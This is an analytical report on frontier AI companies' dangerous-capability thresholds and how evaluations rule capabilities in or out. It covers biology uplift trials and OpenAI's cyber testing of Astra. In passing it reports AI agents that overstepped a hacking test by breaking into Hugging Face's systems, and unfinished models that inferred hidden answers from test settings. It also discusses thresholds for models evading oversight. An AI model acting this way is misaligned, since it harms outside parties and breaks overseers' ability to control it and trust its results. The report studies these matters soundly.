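Open-ended definitions can include both the sabotage and the loss of trust, but a company can more easily argue that a particular harm falls outside them. They are also harder to test against. A team can study whether a model helps someone disable a safety valve, but it is hard to say what result would show a "significant" effect on trust in elections, or how much of a 20-point fall one model caused. Hochul's complaint about specificity concerned a law that already had casualty and damage figures, and it would apply more strongly to a duty without them.

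A casualty threshold suits sudden physical disasters, where a forecast off by a factor of two or three usually still identifies the right kind of harm. Changing the number doesn't make the threshold suitable for slow damage to institutions. A legislature that wants to cover such damage needs a second definition with its own evidence, such as surveys of trust or audits of what chatbots tell voters.

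Even for sudden disasters, California leaves the hardest step to large frontier developers, who must define and assess their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not specify how much help with a virus, or how much hacking skill, corresponds to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

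## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies began writing capability thresholds into their safety policies about two years before California passed its law. Each threshold describes something a model could do, or help a person do, that would require the company to add safeguards.

The three leading policies have all changed a good deal since their first versions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025, which the company was still applying in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

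### Building a threshold

To set a dangerous-capability threshold, Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so".

Assessing the risk of a biological weapon starts with the harm and works back to the person who planned the attack. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack with a dangerous pathogen could plausibly kill or injure that many people. OpenAI's tests divide the path to such an attack into five stages, all of which the attacker has to complete: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

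Suppose a small group with basic scientific training has a 90% chance of completing the first stage. If it gets that far, its chances at the later stages are 50%, 5%, 40% and 50%. These numbers are invented, including the choice of the hardest stage. The chance of completing all five is

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.0045

or a little under half a percent. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 0.5%. A model that raised the third stage from 5% to 25% would raise it to 2.25%, five times the original figure. The third stage is the bottleneck, so the developer should worry most about a model that helps there.

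The last step is to describe the ability that would remove the bottleneck. If novices fail because they have no experienced colleague to tell them what went wrong, the dangerous ability is giving them the advice that colleague would give. OpenAI's threshold is close to this. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021.

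A well-funded team with recent PhDs may manage the laboratory work but lack one of the few people who can design a new weapon. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". Anthropic estimates that such specialists number in the hundreds, and its threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

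Much of this depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the attacker, identify the hardest stage and decide how much help is "meaningful". In the example, a model that raised the third stage from 5% to 7% would increase the group's overall chance of success by 40%, and OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether that counts as meaningful. If the developer misidentifies the hardest stage, its tests may accurately measure the wrong ability.

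All three companies compare a model with a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes access only to the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI. A model therefore can't drop below a threshold just because competitors have caught up.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at the Critical threshold opens a new route with "no ready precedent".

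| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
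| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running |

At the High level, OpenAI must have strong security while it develops the model. In biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs further safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, in case the model itself does something harmful. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

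The 2025 revision both loosened and tightened the policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new version, it can release a model at the High level if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two rules are hard to compare because the new version rates what a model can do and then separately assesses how far safeguards reduce the danger. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of topics for further research. It tightened the policy by making self-improvement a separate category and adding requirements for dangerous models that it uses only internally.

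The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. But it objects that the framework is a weak commitment because its passages on safeguards specify no level of assurance. The criticism is fair, since the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean that one determined attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, or one in ten thousand.

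Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI may do this only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune's summary, which said OpenAI was willing to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already done so.

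OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

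Smaller-scale development continued under tighter controls, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had put on hold. The policy permits this because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers adequate. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it judged Astra by the existing thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023.

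### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it cannot promise to do alone.

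Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Version 3.4 has four thresholds.

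| Threshold | What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve existing protections, including filters on dangerous conversations and stronger security |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
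| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, how staff monitor it, and the level of risk |
| Automated research and development | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports for outside review |

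The industry list is more demanding than Anthropic's own plan. For novel weapons, for example, the list holds that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get dangerous help from the model or steal it. For the same threshold, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong" as those it already uses for known weapons.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deals with California's legal definition in a separate document. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a hacking threshold.

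The fourth threshold shows how hard it is to turn a worry into a test. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years bring

9 × 9 = 81

so a year at double the rate would have to bring an 81-fold gain. Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross this part of the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes, because overall progress would not be speeding up.

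Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold for automated research. In March 2025 Anthropic separated the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher from the ability to speed up the whole field. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that its newest model did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Version 3.0 came out two weeks later, and the current policy has no entry-level threshold. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The current policy still covers that subject, under its third threshold.

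In place of the old promise, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the fourth threshold and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The company also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in such advanced models and can't make a strong case that they are safe. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It may pause in other situations but hasn't promised to.

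In its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

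### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind covers the most domains of the three companies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. It calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". For weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold has much the same wording, and the company describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory.

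Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to the harm itself, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's mostly describe an ability, which is easier to test. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the public cares about, but it leaves more to the company's judgement.

The combined domain has two critical levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

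Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for dangers that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. These lower thresholds should make it less likely that a model goes from ordinary treatment to the strictest measures in one step.

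Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that it has time to prepare. Once a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before release. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, the company needs this approval only for external release, not for internal use or further development.

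The framework also recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, using a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly above level 2 for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for faster AI progress and level 4 for fully automated research. But the company can accept a lower level if, for example, its security matches what others apply to similar models.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the update an improvement because of the tracked levels and the stronger security standard. It criticises the new governance section as thin. That section is a single paragraph that refers to "appropriate oversight" without naming the body that decides.

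### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other developers' policies have a similar structure but differ in how much they commit the company to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all explain how they will hold themselves accountable and update their policies. The first three also say how often they will test models and how they will try to bring out a model's full abilities, but METR did not find either element in xAI's policy. Of the four, only Meta and Microsoft set conditions for halting development.

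### How OpenAI chooses which risks to track

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet all five of its criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. A biological attack meets them fairly easily. Each criterion excludes some of the harms in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

| Criterion | Harm in Recital 110 that it can exclude | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Discriminatory content | Biased lending hurts people, but it is hard to trace a path from it to thousands of deaths |
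| Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for harm | Disruption of a critical sector because many hospitals rely on one faulty model | The danger depends on how many hospitals use the model, which a test of the model can't show |
| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A major accident that kills 200 people | The number of victims is too small |
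| Net new: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021 | False content | People could spread a wrong election date long before 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Gradual damage to democratic processes | Trust in elections falls over years, and governments may be able to restore it |

The severity criterion probably excludes more risks than any other. An attack that seriously injured 800 people would far exceed California's casualty threshold but could still fall below OpenAI's. The company says that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms.

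Some of the other criteria can be read broadly. A harm can count as net new if existing tools could not have caused it at the same scale or cost, or in the hands of the same people. Millions of personalised falsehoods for a few hundred dollars might qualify on cost alone. Someone could also argue that lost trust in elections is beyond repair. An advocate could probably show that election harms meet both of these criteria, but would then have to show that a test of the model tracks them and that they are as severe as OpenAI requires.

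The requirement that a risk be measurable can also exclude very dangerous risks. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people at once, but OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to its research list, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. That may be a sensible use of a testing budget, but the absence of a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a risk is small.

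OpenAI seems to have applied the requirement for an identifiable path to severe harm less strictly to self-improvement. It describes the possible consequences of very fast AI progress as "hard-to-predict", which does not fit well with that requirement. If OpenAI accepts unpredictable consequences for self-improvement, it is not obvious why unpredictability should count against including slow damage to institutions.

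Legal requirements have led OpenAI to address some of the excluded risks again, in a separate document. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and EU requirements, and this document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. However, neither risk is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

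### Are company thresholds worth having?

Capability thresholds give a safety team something specific to look for. It is easier to design an experiment to test whether a model can "help a novice create a known biological threat" than whether it has a "significant impact on the Union market." Publishing the thresholds also lets outsiders dispute a company's conclusion about whether a model meets them. For example, anyone can compare OpenAI's evidence about Astra with the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" and question how many systems count as "many."

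Thresholds can also make a company prepare earlier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes this as the first goal. If a company has said publicly that training a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain protections, its staff have a reason to build those protections in time.

Astra provides some evidence that this works. After the announcement of 7 August, OpenAI began to monitor every use of the model with tools, which it estimates takes about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored. However, the company linked its two-week pause in some training that summer mainly to a separate incident rather than to the threshold. In that incident, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test.

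That incident also exposes a weakness of capability thresholds. A model without a Critical rating carried out the break-in, and Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. The agents' skill mattered, but so did their tendency to overstep their task and their access to outside systems. OpenAI has since accepted that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI and Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth partly address this weakness, since they lead the companies to examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

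The most common criticism of company policies is that developers set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. A company under commercial pressure can rewrite a threshold just as a model approaches it, and outsiders can do little more than criticize the change.

One argument for letting companies revise their thresholds is that some early ones were wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive independently. The company later decided that the level of ability it had set did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more tests. Correcting the same mistake in a law would have taken much longer. This is a good reason to allow revisions, but not to let the company alone approve them. An independent reviewer could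 check whether new evidence supports a change, particularly when a model is already close to the threshold.

Competition makes the problem worse. All three companies can, to some extent, consider what other developers' models can already do. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 21% and still be the more protective of the two. It would also have to show that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but that gets easier as more unprotected models become available. The fixed baselines in the thresholds don't prevent this, because they determine when a model counts as dangerous, not how well the company must protect it. Anthropic adds a procedural check by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any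 risk report in which such reasoning plays a major part.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds don't address harms that build up slowly. If a model gives millions of voters slightly wrong answers without anyone misusing it, no threshold in either policy requires the company to delay its next model. The companies can reasonably say that they deal with such harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI bans political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations. A threshold for every harm in Recital 110 would also be much vaguer than the one for biological weapons, and a vague threshold is easy to ignore. But a usage policy mostly restricts customers, and in the voter example no customer has broken a rule.

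## How evaluations decide whether a threshold has been reached

OpenAI's High threshold in biology covers models that could meaningfully help novices make a known biological threat. Testers can't measure this directly, because no responsible laboratory would ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. They instead give the model safer tasks that need some of the same skills, then judge from the results how much it could help with the dangerous task.

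### A biological evaluation from start to finish

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one threshold judgement in enough detail to follow every step. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but treated it as High but not Critical in biology.

The evaluation starts from the threat pathway. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory work is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice, especially tacit knowledge (learned by doing the work rather than reading about it) and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed), so its tests concentrate on these skills. If novices fail mostly because they can't get the materials, the tests could be accurate and still provide little evidence about the risk.

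The next step is to find a proxy task. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about each procedure, in which an experiment fails because of a realistic mistake that the model has to find and correct. The procedures are not online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

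Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. They can rewrite the prompts, give the model tools, let it compute for longer, or train it further on similar tasks. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompt and supporting software but treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone else might get more out of it.

Developers train models to refuse some questions about biology, which makes scoring harder because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Astra answered 48.4% of the TroubleshootingBench questions correctly and refused some of the others. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises the score to 63.5%. This is deliberately generous, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks,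 leaves out refused questions, which would give a score of about 57%.

The scoring method can decide whether a model passes. On a separate set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra's results are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 errors. Its score is 63% if refusals and incomplete answers count as wrong, and 86% if they are excluded. OpenAI's pass mark was 80%.

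Refusals count as wrong: 38 / 60 ≈ 63%

Refusals left out: 38 / 44 ≈ 86%

Refusals count as correct: 54 / 60 = 90%

Astra fails on the first method and passes on the other two.

OpenAI usually sets a pass mark, which it calls an "indicative threshold", by comparing the model with experts. For TroubleshootingBench, it set the mark at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of the scores of twelve scientists with PhDs. With so few people, the mark depends on roughly the third-best scientist's score, and a different twelve could have moved it by several points. Astra scored 12 points above the mark even before the adjustment for refusals.

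| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests after the adjustment. It failed the one on well-known published procedures, even though it is more likely to have seen those in training than the unpublished ones. It failed partly because that test has a higher pass mark, since the 19 scientists who took it did better than the 12 who took TroubleshootingBench.

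A careful tester also leaves a safety margin. If a model became dangerous at a score of 60%, and better prompts might add ten points to any result, safeguards should start at 50%. OpenAI leaves an unquantified margin by counting refusals as successes, and by treating Astra as High although none of the four tests involved a novice doing anything in a laboratory. The company describes this classification as precautionary and accepts that further laboratory trials might overturn it.

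OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra reached the Critical level, which includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It used four prediction tasks based on laboratory data. In one, Astra received about half the measurements from an unpublished study of 411 small changes to a human protein and had to predict the rest. It scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. In another, it predicted how well variants of a virus shell would assemble. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 but above the 0.288 scored by a simple method that used a freely available protein model.

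Astra missed the threshold on all four tasks, so OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology. The company says three of the four thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them.

### Ruled out, ruled in, or neither

To rule out a dangerous capability, testers have to show that the model lacks something the capability requires. A model that can't find the mistake in a routine laboratory procedure won't be much use to a novice whose experiment keeps failing. One clear failure can be enough if the skill is necessary and the testers tried hard to elicit it. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the skill tested is only one of several things the model would need.

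To conclude that a model has a dangerous capability, testers need evidence of that capability or of something very close to it. If the model passes the tests that could have ruled the capability out, but nobody has shown that the model has it, testers report only that they can't rule it out.

OpenAI reached all three verdicts on Critical cyber capability in the summer of 2026. In July, it ruled out the capability for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could find software flaws and write parts of an attack but couldn't carry out a whole attack by itself. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule it out for Astra, based on a few days of preliminary results and expert opinions. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had the capability, after it broke into a browser and an operating system.

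The best-known case of the middle verdict is Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which included tighter security against theft and filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so "despite threshold uncertainty", as gentic.news puts it. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required these protections, but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

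Companies soon worded other decisions the same way. Later in 2025, OpenAI decided to "treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. This wording lets a company add protections without claiming to have proved them necessary.

It is sensible to add safeguards before a model is proven dangerous, because wrongly leaving them out could do much more harm than wrongly adding them. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 may have inconvenienced some biologists and used some computing power unnecessarily, but if the model was dangerous, waiting for proof might have allowed an attack. However, a company that has already added safeguards has less reason to pay for the experiment that would show whether they were needed. Years of precautionary decisions can therefore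 leave everyone unsure how much these models help a novice carry out an attack.

Precaution also has less effect at the higher thresholds, where companies are more reluctant to assume the worst. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, although it introduced protective measures for both. gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring such abilities biases companies towards the answer "not crossed". This is true of any policy that requires positive evidence before a company acts, because a test that misses a dangerous ability then leads to the same decision as a safe model. The site recommends intermediate warning levels, at which companies would treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work similarly.

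Anthropic has partly moved away from verdicts of this kind. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This allows evidence other than test scores to count. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour causing a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. But this flexibility leaves outsiders without a fixed threshold against which to check the company's conclusion.

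### What the main kinds of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest design and the easiest to repeat. On the virology test in the table above, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that Astra's successor scored about 61%, both on this test and on a new version with answers that are harder to guess through shortcuts.

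A score like that is good evidence that the model knows more about virology troubleshooting than most virologists. It doesn't show that a novice could use the knowledge. The questions come from experts, who describe the failed experiment clearly and include the relevant details. A novice may not notice what went wrong, and may lack the manual skill to follow correct advice.

Agent tasks come closer to real work, because the model has to take many steps and recover from its own mistakes. In one of SecureBio's tests, the model rebuilds published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. In cybersecurity, an agent task can be almost the same as a real attack, because breaking into a real browser on an isolated computer takes the same skill as breaking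 into someone else's.

Tests of biological ability can't reproduce the whole task on a computer, because at some point someone has to handle the organisms. Simulation is one way to get closer. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the research company Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated automated laboratory. Another new test measures scientific judgement by having the model estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Testers compare its estimates with 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. Using unpublished results protects well against memorised answers, but 21 are too few to distinguish between two models of similar ability.

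In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and follow up on whatever looks worrying. SecureBio has its virologists do this in addition to running its benchmarks. Experts can discover kinds of dangerous help that nobody had thought to write a question about, and can judge whether a fluent answer is useful. However, their findings are hard to reproduce, and if they find nothing, they may have run out of time. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after it got access to the model.

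Most thresholds for biological weapons refer to uplift, which only a controlled trial measures directly. Organisers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and compare the results. They assign people at random because those who choose to use AI may also be better at laboratory work. These trials are slow and expensive, which tempts organisers to keep the groups small.

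### Why a trial with forty people may settle nothing

Suppose a company recruits 40 volunteers with basic scientific training and internet access, and gives half of them the model. One of the 20 people without the model completes the procedure (5%), as do three of the 20 with it (15%), so the measured uplift is ten percentage points. The company had decided in advance that an uplift of 15 points would count as meaningful.

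Luck could easily have produced that result. If one more person in the first group had succeeded and one fewer in the second, the uplift would have vanished. A 95% confidence interval puts a range on this uncertainty. If the company ran the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. For two groups of n people with success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

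(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With the numbers from the trial, this gives

0.10 ± 1.96 × √[(0.05 × 0.95)/20 + (0.15 × 0.85)/20] ≈ 0.10 ± 0.18

The interval runs from −8 to +28 percentage points. The approximation is rough for so few successes, but better methods give an interval at least as wide. The data are compatible with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that raises their success rate from 5% to 33%. The company could truthfully announce that it had found "no statistically significant uplift", and many readers would take that to mean the model was safe.

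Larger groups with the same success rates would give clearer answers.

| People in each group | Successes without and with the model | 95% interval for the uplift | Verdict on a 15-point uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 and 3 | −8 to +28 points | Neither ruled in nor ruled out |
| 100 | 5 and 15 | +2 to +18 points | The model helps, but perhaps by less than 15 points |
| 500 | 25 and 75 | +6 to +14 points | Ruled out |

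The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of volunteers, so halving its width takes four times as many. Ruling out a 15-point uplift takes a trial of a thousand people, each of whom may spend days or weeks in a laboratory, and the developer would probably have released another model by the time the trial ended.

Even a trial of that size would have limits. Volunteers are less motivated than someone who has decided to kill people, so they may give up sooner. The organisers must use a harmless procedure, which may be easier or harder than the dangerous one. Volunteers who have used AI every day for years may get much more out of the same model than those who haven't, so the result depends on whom the company recruits. Trials are still useful, but these problems are a reason to read their results together with question sets and expert judgement, as OpenAI does when it cites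 earlier laboratory trials in its verdict on Astra.

### How OpenAI ruled in a cyber capability

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity concerns attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance. The company reports no pass marks for deciding whether a model has reached this level, though it uses them in biology. Its staff weighed automated benchmarks, tests led by their own experts, and results from an outside company.

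The testing began with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model earns credit for each step towards taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even on the setting that gave it the least time to reason. The flaws were public, and OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra might have read about them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different published one that it recalled.

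OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less computation. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the tests closest to the wording of the threshold, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system, and told it to break in. The model could run up to 64 helper agents at once. Human experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating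 system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

The outside company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

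The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and this evidence doesn't clearly meet it. OpenAI's own experts tested a browser and an operating system, which most people wouldn't call "many", and Irregular's results could support a verdict of "not yet". OpenAI had to use its judgement to choose between the ratings the evidence allowed, and it chose the stricter one. A company that wanted a lower rating could have cited the same results and argued that Astra still failed against the best defences.

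Later models have kept the rating. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement. Astra's predecessor had fallen short of that level in September, when it solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments.

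### Where verdicts go wrong

Saturated tests are the most visible problem. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity, and thinks two of its four biology tests for that level may also be saturated. Developers can still use a saturated test to help conclude that a model has reached the lower level, but the test can't show how far above that level the model is, so it can't help rule out the next one. Developers then have to write harder tests, often with little experience of what a dangerous score would be.

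Some tests also have faults that testers notice only later. OpenAI used to measure progress towards the Critical level in biology with a task in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The number of correct answers was supposed to be hidden, but some unfinished versions of Astra inferred it from the name of a setting in the test software. The final version scored 0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model approached the task more than its ability to predict protein binding. OpenAI has dropped the test.

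Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because the result doesn't show whether the model could have done better. If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure, although Astra needed only five more hours to succeed. Limits on computing power, tools and the number of helper agents can also hide a capability, and a determined attacker could increase all three. Testers who want to rule a capability out should therefore spend at least as much effort as the attacker they have in mind, but few outside evaluators have the time or money to do so.

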